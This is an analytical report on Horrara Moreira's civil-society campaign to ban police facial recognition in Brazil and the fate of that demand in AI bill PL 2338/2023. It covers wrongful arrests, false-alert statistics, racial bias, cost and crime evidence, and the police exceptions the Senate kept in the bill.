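# Horrara Moreira's campaign to ban facial recognition in Brazil's AI bill

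## Horrara Moreira, the campaign and the bill

Horrara Moreira is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on data protection and police surveillance. She coordinated Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"), a civil-society campaign that since 2022 has sought a ban on facial recognition in public security, which in practice means policing. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find out who someone is. The ban would not affect phone unlocking, airport boarding or other uses outside policing. Supporters of the ban have tried to write it into PL 2338/2023, Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and in October 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

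Moreira is a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, a research association, according to *Horrara Moreira*, an undated speaker biography from Rio2C, a conference in Rio de Janeiro. She also belongs to AqualtuneLab, a collective concerned with law, technology and race, and sits on the city of Rio de Janeiro's data protection council. When the biography appeared, she was studying for a master's degree in regulation law at the Getulio Vargas Foundation. Her first degree is in law. The Rio2C biography lists it as from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, but two biographies in Portuguese list a separate institution, UNIRIO, the Federal University of the State of Rio de Janeiro. UNIRIO is probably correct, since a translator could easily have dropped "of the State".

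The dates of her time leading the campaign are only approximate. She wrote its guide for lawyers in December 2022, and Brasil de Fato (2023), a left-wing news outlet, interviewed her as coordinator in December 2023. Rio2C calls her the former coordinator, so she left the post sometime after that interview.

### The open letter and what followed it

Coalizão Direitos na Rede ("the coalition"), a network of more than 50 digital-rights organisations, launched the campaign in June 2022 at the Fórum da Internet, a national meeting on internet policy. Moreira told Brasil de Fato that the coalition's members had concluded there was no safe way to use facial recognition in Brazil, and that, given the country's history, the technology had a particular effect on mass imprisonment.

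The founding document, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), is dated 8 March 2022. The copy that reached the Senate that June lists 46 organisations and about 130 individuals as signatories. The organisations include AqualtuneLab, Data Privacy Brasil, the consumer institute IDEC, Access Now and the Tor Project from abroad, and several unions and associations of street vendors in Recife. Moreira is not among the individuals listed in that copy, so the letter's arguments are the coalition's and not hers personally.

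The signatories make five demands, all confined to public security:

1. A prohibition on facial recognition at every level of the federation, including in contracts with private suppliers.
2. An end to existing projects, with a route to redress for people whose rights they have violated.
3. Published impact reports covering spending, stops and arrests, and rates of false positives (alerts that wrongly match a person to someone the police want) and false negatives.
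4. A refusal by companies, banks and development agencies to supply or fund such projects.
5. Action by public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority in favour of a ban, in court if necessary.

A federal law could impose the ban and require much of the reporting the campaign asked for. The campaign's other demands depend on companies and public bodies choosing to act, so even a complete win in Congress would not meet them all.

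The coalition's letter explicitly calls for a ban and rejects a moratorium, because its members hold that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates rights even when the system makes no mistakes. A moratorium would make sense if the problem were bad software, since it could be lifted once the software improved, but falling error rates, however welcome, do not answer this main objection. The coalition also argues that software that recognised Black, Indigenous or trans people more accurately would make them easier to follow. If the coalition is right, no accuracy test could make police use acceptable.

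Moreira's own text for the campaign relies more on how well the technology performs. In the guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, Moreira (2022) reviews misidentifications, wrongful police stops and public spending, and concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" is not worth its cost. She also appeals to the scale of the rights violations, so the two documents do not contradict each other. But unlike the coalition's argument, an argument based on the current state of development would weaken if the police had better software.

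The guide came out of a workshop with members of Rio de Janeiro's public defender's office and other jurists. Moreira drafted it, three colleagues revised it, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, supported it. It is short and practical, with links to press reports of individual cases. Its central question for lawyers is how police use of facial recognition affects the work of the courts.

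Other materials aim at the street. In its own list, 

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira offers slides, Instagram filters, stickers, stencils, leaflets, posters to paste on walls, and a printable face mask to wear at protests. It also offers 12 cards for group discussion. The organiser asks players to complete the sentence on each card, then to imagine how they would answer if they were richer, older or living in another city. Players show whether they are for or against police facial recognition at the start and again at the end.

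Campaign members also argued their case during elections. Days before the 2022 vote, Iara Moura, a journalist and campaign member, wrote an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato against Capitão Wagner, a candidate for governor of Ceará. He had promised facial recognition in public and private institutions to identify criminals.

### From camera to police stop

Fernandes, Branco and colleagues (2024) observe in a technical note for IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, that Brazilians encounter facial recognition in policing, in public services and when they unlock their phones, and that they often can't see how it works. To unlock, a phone compares the face in front of it only with its owner's, while a police system compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, a database of wanted or suspected people.

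Facial recognition begins with a camera in a street, station or stadium that films everyone who passes. Software finds the faces in each frame and cuts them out. A neural network then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system scores how similar the new template is to each one on the watchlist. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the system alerts the police, who may then stop the person and check their identity.

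Let x be the template of the passing face, y₁ to yₙ the templates on the watchlist, and s the similarity score. The system sends an alert when the largest of s(x, y₁), …, s(x, yₙ) is at least the threshold, t. Whoever configures the system chooses t. Lowering it flags more wanted people, but also more strangers who happen to look like them. Better software reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it as long as some strangers score higher than some true matches.

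The number of false matches also depends on how many comparisons a system makes. In a hypothetical case, if 100,000 people passed a set of cameras in a day and the watchlist had 1,000 names, the system would make 100 million comparisons. Even if it wrongly matched only one pair in a million, it would produce about 100 false matches.

People also readily mistake a similarity score for the probability that the match is right. Moreira's guide quotes a 2019 press report from Rio de Janeiro of a "more than 70%" chance that a woman was a fugitive, when she was somebody else. In her 2023 interview, Moreira said that the harmful error is linking a face to the wrong name, which can lead to a police stop, and not simply failing to recognise someone.

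Moreira asks who decides which people go on a facial recognition watchlist, and by what criteria, when no specific law sets them. The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, treats facial biometrics as sensitive data but leaves processing for public security to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when she wrote. She also asks whether municipal guards, the state police forces and the national intelligence agency should all have access to the same facial data.

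The guide distinguishes facial recognition from photographic recognition, since many people confuse the two. In photographic recognition, the police show a victim an album of suspects, and the victim picks one out from memory, under rules in the Code of Criminal Procedure. Moreira counts this practice among the main causes of judicial error in Brazil, citing false memories, suggestion and badly prepared officers. She says facial recognition software also makes frequent mistakes, though it can look like a solution to these problems. But the two methods fail in different ways, so we can infer little about either one from evidence of errors in the other.

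### How widely police use it

Police use of facial recognition in Brazil has grown since 2014, and a 2019 Justice Ministry ordinance consolidated it, according to *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by the public-security research centre CESeC and the federal public defender's office (DPU). The ordinance let states pay for such systems from the National Public Security Fund.

CESeC had counted about 200 facial recognition projects by the end of 2023. The 2025 survey found 337 active ones, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. Pablo Nunes, CESeC's coordinator, gave deputies the latest figures on 30 September 2025. His *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* reports 442 projects and 87 million people potentially watched, or about two in five Brazilians.

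Nobody has counted how many of those people a camera has actually scanned, so the word "potentially" matters. Between the two 2025 counts, the number of projects rose by almost a third, but the number of people rose by only about 7%. This is consistent with projects spreading into smaller towns, although better counting could also explain some of it. CESeC is also a party to the dispute. It signed the open letter, and Nunes used the same presentation to ask for a general prohibition.

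### The bill's course through Congress

The coalition put its demand to the Senate before the bill existed. In 2022 a commission of jurists was preparing a draft law on AI for the Senate. On 20 June the coalition's secretariat emailed the commission the open letter, with a copy to the data protection authority, and the Senate's mail system marked the message as possible spam.

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 the following year, building on the jurists' draft. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the bill then went to a temporary committee on AI. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the report and proposes the text for a vote. Critics of police facial recognition spoke at the committee's hearings. On 31 October 2023 the committee discussed AI and criminal justice with Tarcízio Silva,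 a Mozilla Foundation researcher who had signed the open letter, and with the intelligence coordinator of the national public security secretariat. Paula Guedes, from the coalition's working group on AI, spoke at another hearing on 2 July 2024.

Gomes presented a report in June 2024 and revised it repeatedly as amendments came in, eventually numbered up to 244. The committee approved his text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December, with four senators recorded in opposition. The bill prohibits identifying people biometrically at a distance and in real time in places open to the public, but makes exceptions for the police. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

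A special committee there took up the bill. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), Moreira's employer, counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, the day of Nunes's presentation. The committee was still gathering opinions on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza that Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his text, that other business was blocking the agenda, and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate's agreement matters because the bill started there, so senators will decide on any changes the Chamber makes. If deputies removed the police exceptions, senators could restore them.

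By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). That is its last confirmed status, and the Chamber appears not to have voted on it by early December. The technology bill that the Chamber passed on 3 December 2026 was a separate proposal on competition in digital markets, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026).

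## Wrongful arrests, racial bias and cost

Moreira argues that facial recognition misidentifies people and that outdated court records add to the mistakes. She says Black and trans people suffer more of these errors, better software would not remove the racism, and spending on the technology does little to improve safety. These claims are largely independent, so an error in one would not necessarily undermine the rest.

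### What the guide's numbers measure

In her guide for lawyers, Moreira reports that police at Rio's Maracanã stadium detained 11 people in 2019 because of facial recognition, 7 of whom the system had wrongly matched. She adds that only 3.6% of 903 alerts in Bahia that year led to arrest warrants. The two figures can't be compared directly as error rates, because the first is a share of people detained and the second is a share of alerts.

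Seven mistakes in 11 stops is a terrible error rate (64%), but the sample is very small. Even if the stops had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). In fact, they all came from one operation at one stadium, using 2019 software. The trial went badly, but it is weak evidence of how often a newer system makes mistakes.

The 903 alerts all came from one event, a street carnival in the city of Feira de Santana. Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo report in Brasil de Fato that the cameras there captured more than 1.3 million faces, and that the alerts led to 18 served warrants and 15 arrests. The 3.6% seems to come from adding the warrants and arrests, since 33 is 3.6% of 903. Served warrants alone would be 2%.

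The other 96.4% were not necessarily misidentifications. An operator may reject an alert before anyone acts on it, or a patrol may lose the person in the crowd. One wanted person can also set off several cameras. Bahia's public security secretariat, SSP-BA (2019), reported 152 "positive alerts" at that year's Carnival, from which police stopped 32 people and took them in. At least 120 alerts led to no one being taken in, and it is unclear from the published figures how many of those were wrong. The secretariat listed one arrest, on a homicide warrant, and gave no outcome for the other 31 people. Those 31 cases are more worrying than the unused alerts because police took the people in.

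### Why most alerts can be false

In Feira de Santana, the system raised only about 7 alerts per 10,000 faces, but few of them led to an arrest. The same tends to happen with any system that searches a large crowd for a few people.

Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 10 of them are wanted. Suppose also that the system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

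- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

So only 9 of about 109 alerts, or 8%, identify a wanted person, even though the software correctly ignores 99.9% of people who are not wanted. In general, if w is the share of the crowd who are wanted, h the hit rate and f the false-match rate, the share of alerts that are correct is wh / (wh + (1 − w)f). When w is tiny, most alerts are correct only if f is even smaller.

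Moreira's guide also quotes an 81% error rate from London. A fairly good matching system could produce such a rate if it was looking for very few people. But police act on alerts, so the 8% matters more than the 99.9% to a passer-by whom the system flags.

### Leitão, Davi and the stops in Sergipe

Police came for José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, at his home in Ilha Grande, in the northeastern state of Piauí, in 2021. The Federal District's police identification institute had used facial recognition and confused him with a credit card fraudster there. According to Moreira's guide, officers treated him roughly, took him away without explanation and held him for three days before admitting the mistake. He lost work and described lasting emotional effects. According to the guide, the Piauí police took him to the Federal District, but two lawyers writing in Brasil de Fato say it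 was the Federal District's civil police who surprised him at home. The match apparently came from an investigation, not from live biometric identification by a street camera.

In The Intercept's *Bahia is becoming a facial recognition laboratory* (2021), Davi describes how military police approached him at a bus stop in Salvador, where he was waiting with a friend after work. Cameras at Lapa metro station had matched him to a wanted man, and the police had then followed him past 15 stations, over 22 kilometres. An officer looked back and forth between Davi's face, his identity card and a phone, saw that he was the wrong man, and let him go.

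A human check cleared Davi, but only after the police had tracked him across the city. Official error counts can miss cases like his. Pedro Diogo, a lawyer who studies surveillance, told The Intercept that when officers in Bahia notice a mistaken match, they end the stop without recording it.

In April 2024, in the neighbouring state of Sergipe, military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, from the stands during the state football final in Aracaju. They took him to a room, searched him roughly and questioned him. They told him only after checking his documents that the stadium's system had confused him with a fugitive. His complaint spread on social media and the state government suspended police use of the technology, Alex Rodrigues reported for Agência Brasil, the public news agency. Police in Aracaju also stopped an innocent Black woman three times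 at one street festival, and she wet herself from fear during one of the stops, according to the Brazilian preface to *De Olho nos Vigilantes*, a report by the civil liberties network INCLO.

Rodrigues reports that CESeC had found 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. That is an undercount, since São Paulo's figures contain more than twice as many in a single year.

### Expired warrants and São Paulo's record

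Moreira told Expresso Carioca, a news site, that people also face wrongful arrest because of warrants that have expired or that police have already served. One case in her guide involved both a false match and an outdated watchlist. Rio's cameras matched a woman sitting on the pavement to a convicted murderer who was already in prison and should no longer have been on the watchlist.

The best Brazilian data on this come from Smart Sampa, São Paulo's municipal camera programme. When the system raises an alert, an operator compares the two faces and checks that the warrant is active before sending a patrol. The city government's *Relatório de Transparência* covers the first six months, and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the next six.

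| Result | Nov 2024 to May 2025 | May to Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken in and released: outdated warrant | 53 | 88 |
| Taken in and released: faulty record | 6 | 5 |
| Taken in and released: wrong face | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, São Paulo police detained 59 people because the software misidentified them (2.3% of those stopped) and 141 because of outdated warrants (5.5%). Moreira was right about court records, which caused more than twice as many wrongful detentions as the software did. Half of the outdated warrants were for unpaid child support.

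The city government also says that nobody was arrested because of a face mismatch. This is true only if taking someone to a police station and holding them there doesn't count as an arrest. In 2025 the cameras at a São Paulo health clinic matched an 80-year-old Black man to a white man accused of rape, and police released him after 10 hours, according to INCLO. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reports that armed police burst into a mental health centre and handcuffed a patient over a warrant that was no longer valid. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake", and the city government blames outdated warrants on the judiciary. The judiciary does keep those records, but the cameras make outdated warrants more dangerous, because one can now bring armed officers to a clinic.

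Misidentifications rose from 1.8% of stops in the first period to 2.7% in the second, even though the city had raised the similarity threshold from 90% to 92%. A possible explanation is that the camera network expanded and the watchlist grew from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, so each passing face was compared with more than twice as many others. But the numbers are small, and the rise could be due to chance.

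Rio's military police report a worse rate. Major Agdan Fernandes told a state assembly hearing that 9% to 10% of stops under the system launched on 31 December 2023 were false positives, and that the system had led to 330 arrests, according to Brasil de Fato. At the 10% rate, if all the remaining stops ended in arrests, about 37 people were wrongly stopped. The police proposed a rule against arresting anyone on a face match alone.

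São Paulo's 2.3% and Rio's 10% are far below the 64% at the Maracanã. Rodrigues quotes a statement by CESeC and the federal public defender's office that more than half of Brazilian stops prompted by facial recognition involved a misidentified person, which is hard to reconcile with either city's figure. The official figures come from the bodies running the cameras and could be too low, but they would have to be far too low for "more than half" to be true of either city today.

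### Who bears the errors

Moreira said in her 2023 interview that facial recognition makes disproportionately more mistakes with Black and trans faces, citing research that she did not name. The survey by CESeC and the public defender's office cites international studies in which error rates were, in some cases, 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. Such ratios matter, but they don't show how common the errors are, since an error rate of one in ten thousand is also 100 times a rate of one in a million.

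A low average false-match rate can hide a moderate gap between groups. If the same hypothetical crowd of 100,000 were split into two equal groups, group A might have a false-match rate of 0.05% and group B 0.15%. The average would still be 0.1% and there would still be about 100 false alerts, but about 25 would fall on group A and 75 on group B.

It is much harder to establish whether Brazilian police systems have such a gap. The most quoted statistic comes from the Network of Security Observatories, a research group that tracked 151 arrests made with facial recognition in four states between March and October 2019. Hercog and Melo report in Brasil de Fato that 90.5% of those arrested were Black, among the cases where the group could determine race. But this figure includes correct arrests, so it doesn't directly measure mistakes. It may also differ little from ordinary policing. The Intercept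 cites a report by Bahia's public defenders in which 98.8% of people arrested in the act in Salvador were Black.

Moreira notes in her guide that every case it describes involves a Black, brown or non-white person. She picked those cases as illustrations, so they show that the harm is real but not how it is distributed. In a later case, the police system wrongly identified Daiane de Souza Melo, who runs racial equality policy for the city of Nova Iguaçu, as a wanted person while she was attending Rio's state conference on racial equality.

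Official data don't show whether the system is racially biased. In the second half-year, São Paulo's city government had no race on record for 27 of the 36 people police took in after a mistaken facial match. The other nine entries are doubtful because the city takes race from the arrest warrant, which in a mistaken match belongs to someone else. By that method, the 80-year-old Black man from the clinic would apparently be recorded as white. Rio's police told the state assembly that they had no figures on Black people wrongly identified, because race is self-declared. Morando told AFP that "Smart Sampa has no prejudice", but his city's data neither support nor disprove that claim.

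There is even less evidence on trans people. Moreira's guide notes that ageing, bodily changes and changes of gender can alter a face. This explains why software might fail to match a trans person with an old photograph of themselves, but not why it would match them with a stranger, which is the mistake that gets people stopped. São Paulo classifies its cases only as male or female, so its reports provide no evidence on trans people.

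### Training data, watchlists and patrols

Moreira described to Expresso Carioca how racism gets into the software. Developers have to teach it who is a man, a woman, white or Black, she said, and if they give it more information about Black people, it could indicate that Black people commit more crimes than white people.

This is wrong as a description of face matching. A matcher only produces a similarity score, which has nothing to do with crime. Developers can train it without racial labels, and more pictures of Black faces would normally make it better at telling Black people apart. Luciano Oliveira, a computer vision specialist, told The Intercept that software trained mostly on white faces may have more trouble with Black faces, and that a system for Bahia needs training on Black faces in particular. Moreira's worry does apply to a different kind of tool, software that predicts who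 will commit crimes or where.

Her broader claim, that racism would survive near-perfect accuracy, doesn't depend on that mistake. The watchlist alone can produce unequal results. Suppose the software is equally accurate for groups A and B, and only ever confuses people with others in their own group. If 800 of the 1,000 people on the watchlist belong to group B and 200 to group A, an innocent passer-by from group B has four times as many potential lookalikes on the list as one from group A, and so about four times the risk of a false match. If courts and police have pursued Black people more readily, the resulting warrants put more Black people on the watchlist, which raises the risk of a false match for innocent Black people.

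Camera placement and police behaviour add to this, and fixing the software's training would not change either. A district with more cameras will produce more stops, whatever the software does, and most Smart Sampa arrests have taken place in outlying neighbourhoods, according to AFP. The harm a false alert does also depends on how officers respond. In Salvador in 2020, cameras matched a disabled 25-year-old man to a robbery suspect, and his mother said the policeman arrived pointing a gun at her son's head.

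So Moreira is right that better accuracy can't remove the racism, but it can reduce the harm. If both false-match rates in the hypothetical crowd fell by 90%, false alerts would drop from about 25 to 2.5 in group A and from about 75 to 7.5 in group B. The ratio would still be three to one, but group B would be spared more false alerts.

Rio's police use software from NTechLab, a Russian company that ranked first on police photographs in a 2021 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, and nineteenth in 2025 among some 400 companies. Four of the force's own officers, Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), report those rankings in *Reconhecimento Facial*. Police photographs are much easier to match than faces in a moving crowd, though, and a system with a high overall rank can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 showed bias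 persisting despite technical progress, but his slides don't identify the studies.

### What the money buys

Moreira's guide states that Bahia spent R$665 million on facial recognition in 2021, but that was the value of a contract. Biometric Update's *Brazil's Bahia State contracts $131M facial recognition system to tackle criminality* reports that the governor authorised that sum for a system covering Salvador and 77 other cities. The Intercept describes a partnership with the companies Oi and Avantia that would connect 4,095 cameras in those 77 cities, and the state's announcement also included number-plate recognition. CESeC and the public defender's office later counted only R$160 million of public investment across the 23 states and federal units that answered them, apparently including Bahia. The two figures can't both be complete counts of the same thing, so R$665 million is best treated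 as the most Bahia had committed under this contract, which covered more than facial recognition.

In an interview with Brasil de Fato, Moreira cited a calculation by Panóptico, CESeC's facial recognition project, that Bahia's spending could have run a major hospital for 32 years and bought 1,500 ambulances. This comparison is a fair way to ask whether the state has its priorities right, but it depends heavily on which spending figure is used.

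Facial recognition has helped police make arrests. Bahia had captured 215 wanted people in two and a half years by 2021, and SSP-BA's *Esquema de Segurança Carnaval 2026* (2026) lists 1,346 facial recognition cameras for that year's Carnival. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*, from October 2026, credits the programme with returning 3,629 fugitives to prison and helping with 6,850 arrests in the act. Arrests in the act don't require a watchlist, so ordinary cameras could have led to many of them.

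Ferreira and colleagues found that facial recognition in central Rio in 2024 was 309 times as effective as traditional stops at capturing fugitives. This is not very surprising, because officers acting on an alert already have a reason to think the person is wanted, whereas an ordinary stop may begin with no such information. The result is good evidence that the system finds fugitives, but it does not show whether crime falls.

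Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, according to Nunes. At that rate, the 2,351 arrests in its first year cost roughly R$51,000 each. This comparison is a little unfair, because the programme also located 102 missing people and helped recover stolen vehicles. But almost half of those arrested were listed under "other" offences, and nearly all of these people owed child support, according to a lawyers' network report quoted by AFP. Those arrested also included 266 people wanted for robbery and 85 wanted for homicide.

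The city government says that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. But crime rises and falls for many reasons, and a fall after the cameras arrived doesn't show that they caused it. In Salvador, for example, The Intercept looked at two areas with 34 ordinary cameras each and found that property crime between 2012 and 2019 fell by 84% in one and rose by 12.7% in the other.

Nunes presented deputies with a study of Smart Sampa that used a better method, difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that didn't:

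effect = (change in crime with the policy) − (change in crime without it)

The study found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators relative to similar cities without the system. If robberies fell by 15% in both São Paulo and those cities, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. This method works only if crime would have followed the same trend in both places without the system, and a small benefit may not produce a statistically significant result. The study came out before the end of 2025, so it can't have tested the city's full-year claim.

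Older evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Thalita Lima, who coordinates Panóptico, told Expresso Carioca that street robbery and crimes against life in Salvador did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022, and that crime rose during Rio's 2019 pilot. Those look like simple before-and-after comparisons, which have the same weakness as the city's 15% figure. The São Paulo study is the best support for Moreira's claim that the spending does little to improve safety, but an evaluation covering all of 2025 and 2026 could still overturn its findings.

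## Ban or exceptions for live biometric identification

Errors, bias and cost could each justify several different laws. A ban would forbid police use of facial recognition with no end date. A moratorium would suspend it until a condition was met, such as a new law or a successful audit. Regulated use would let police keep using it within limits, for example with a court order or only for serious crimes. The dispute over PL 2338/2023 is mostly about live biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance and in real time in places open to the public.

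Moreira wants a ban because, she argues, Brazil has no safe way to use the technology. In her 2023 interview with Brasil de Fato, she pointed to mass imprisonment, the lack of a law authorising the practice, and cameras that rarely, if ever, carry a notice that they are scanning faces. These are good reasons to stop using it now. But Congress could fix the last two problems fairly quickly, so on their own those two support a moratorium at least as well as a ban.

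The case for a permanent ban depends largely on the coalition's view that scanning crowds violates rights however well the software works. *Carta Aberta* (2022), the copy of the open letter that reached the Senate, adds that no technical or legal protection can totally eliminate the threat. That is true, but it is also true of phone taps, which Brazil regulates rather than bans. The choice between a ban and exceptions should depend on how much harm would remain after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it.

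Some of the campaign's allies had earlier worked on regulating facial recognition. *Regulação do reconhecimento facial no setor público* (2021), by Instituto Igarapé and Data Privacy Brasil Research, compared ways for legislators to regulate the technology for "responsible" use. By June 2022, Data Privacy Brasil had signed the letter demanding a ban. The two positions are compatible because the paper covered the whole public sector and the letter covered only policing.

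### The gap in data protection law

The LGPD sets out when a shop may scan its customers' faces and what rights those customers have, but Congress has never passed the separate law needed for policing. Moreira told Brasil de Fato that no legislation authorises the state to use facial recognition and process the data, though she said every Brazilian state was already using it. The Justice Ministry's 2019 ordinance helped states pay for the cameras, and the Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos' *Resolução Nº 17, de 10 de novembro de 2025* (2025), on facial recognition in public spaces, had the unanimous support of the council's members. But neither the ministry nor the council can pass the law that the LGPD calls for.

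Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a joint statement by the campaign and the coalition, argues that the LGPD's general principles still apply to policing. Police would then need a definite purpose for collecting data, could collect only what that purpose required, and would have to account for what they did. According to the statement, the national data protection authority took the same view in a 2023 technical note. The Constitution also protects personal data, so a court could stop a police system without waiting for Congress. But these general principles don't specify who may go on a watchlist or how long police may keep facial data.

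The lack of a law authorising the cameras is a strong argument against current police use but a weak one for a permanent ban, because Congress could pass such a law. CESeC and the federal public defender's office want a specific national law, standard protocols and regular independent audits, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). CESeC also signed the letter calling for a ban, so it may see regulation as the best it can get for now.

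### From the 2023 bill to the Senate's text

Senator Pacheco's original bill, as the Senado Federal printed it, allowed police to use live identification only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation in connection with an individual criminal case. No such law existed, so the clause would have worked as a moratorium, requiring police to stop until Congress passed one.

Senator Gomes presented a new draft on 24 April 2024. Its Article 14 prohibited live biometric identification, with four exceptions: criminal inquiries and trials, victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and fugitives and warrants.

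| | 2023 bill, Article 15 | April 2024 draft, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific federal law | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Court order | Necessary in every case | Explicitly necessary only for criminal inquiries and trials |
| Criminal inquiries and trials | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | All but minor offences, if there are reasonable signs of guilt and no other way to get the evidence |
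| Victims and missing people | Exception | Exception, extended to serious and imminent threats to life or safety |
| Crimes in progress | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years |
| Fugitives and warrants | No separate exception | Any fugitive defendant, arrest warrant or court-ordered restriction |
| Human review of a match | Before police take any action | Necessary, but at no stated point |

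The April draft was stricter in some ways. Its prohibition wasn't limited to the police, so it would apparently have stopped a shop from scanning customers for known shoplifters. Its exceptions also left out less serious crimes in progress. The 2023 bill had a practical problem, since police can hardly get a court order in time for a crime that is already happening.

But the fourth exception was a large concession to the police. It set no minimum seriousness, so a warrant for unpaid child support would qualify, and such warrants account for nearly half of the arrests made with São Paulo's Smart Sampa cameras. The 2023 bill would probably have ruled those searches out, because owing child support is not in itself a crime with a sentence above two years. The April draft also had a weaker rule on human review, and an officer who compared the two faces only after stopping someone would arguably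 have complied with it.

On 9 May 2024 the campaign, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and four other groups sent Gomes an amendment. The amendment ended Article 14 at the word "prohibited" and struck out all four exceptions. The groups complained that the draft had removed even the minimal guarantees of the 2023 bill by dropping the requirement for a federal law and adding permitted uses.

Even this amendment would not have achieved everything the campaign wanted. Its signatories objected to biometric identification in public places "in real time or not", but they appear to have left the words "in real time" in the article. If so, police could still have run facial recognition on recorded images. The Federal District's police apparently came to suspect José Domingos Leitão, the bricklayer whom officers held for three days, in this way.

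Gomes kept the exceptions. In July 2024 the coalition called the bill a good guide for regulating AI but still asked for a ban on police use, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 has the same four exceptions in substance, now in Article 13, item VII. It adds a requirement that police who use live identification against a crime in progress inform a judge immediately. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the committee approved the bill after a deal between the parties, by a symbolic vote, which doesn't record individual votes. It is therefore hard to tell which senators wanted the police exceptions.

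Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect public security. The campaign and the coalition replied in December 2025 that the exceptions cover every current use in policing and criminal prosecution. The campaign seems to be right. Smart Sampa is mainly used to find people with outstanding warrants, which the fourth exception permits, and it is hard to name an existing police programme that the Senate's text would shut down.

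In the same reply, the campaign and the coalition asked for less than they had in 2024. They called for control mechanisms, limits, independent studies and public consultation, but did not ask Ribeiro to delete every exception. They still described police use as manifestly unconstitutional, so they seem to have changed their tactics rather than their views. Ribeiro wanted looser rules and was unlikely to accept a total ban.

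### One wanted person, everyone scanned

The central argument of the May 2024 amendment is that finding a wanted person requires scanning every passer-by, so even a narrow exception puts everyone under surveillance. This argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The coalition adds that such surveillance can discourage people from speaking or gathering freely, whether or not they are on a watchlist.

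Suppose police are looking for a missing child at a stadium, and 40,000 people come through the gates. The software has to make a template of all 40,000 faces and compare each one with the child's photograph. Now suppose police use the same cameras to look for people with warrants, and the watchlist has 172,000 faces, as São Paulo's did in 2025. The software still scans 40,000 people, but it makes 6.88 billion comparisons. If one comparison in 100 million produced a false match, the expected number of false alerts would be:

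- Missing child: 40,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0004
- Warrant search: 6,880,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 69

The coalition is right that the purpose of a search doesn't change how many people the cameras scan on a given day, but the purpose greatly affects how many innocent people the police might stop. Police can also switch the system off once they find a missing child. Someone will always have an outstanding warrant, so a warrant search can run at every football match and on every street for as long as the city pays for it. The coalition's argument is therefore much stronger against the exception for warrants than against the one for missing people.

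The exception for crimes in progress raises another difficulty, because a man robbing a shop may not be on any watchlist. To identify him, the police would need photographs of people they are not looking for. The coalition warns that this exception could greatly increase the number of Brazilians in biometric databases, with cameras constantly identifying them in public.

The campaign and the coalition also say that comparing everyone with a criminal database imposes a collective "penalty of suspicion" and violates the presumption of innocence. This argument is less convincing as it stands, because number-plate readers check every passing car and stadium guards search every bag, and few people would call either a punishment. But face scanning is harder to avoid, since people can choose to go out without a car or a bag. A network of face-scanning cameras could also reveal who went to a protest,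 a church or a clinic, and surveillance on that scale would be worrying even if nobody regarded it as a penalty.

### How far safeguards could go

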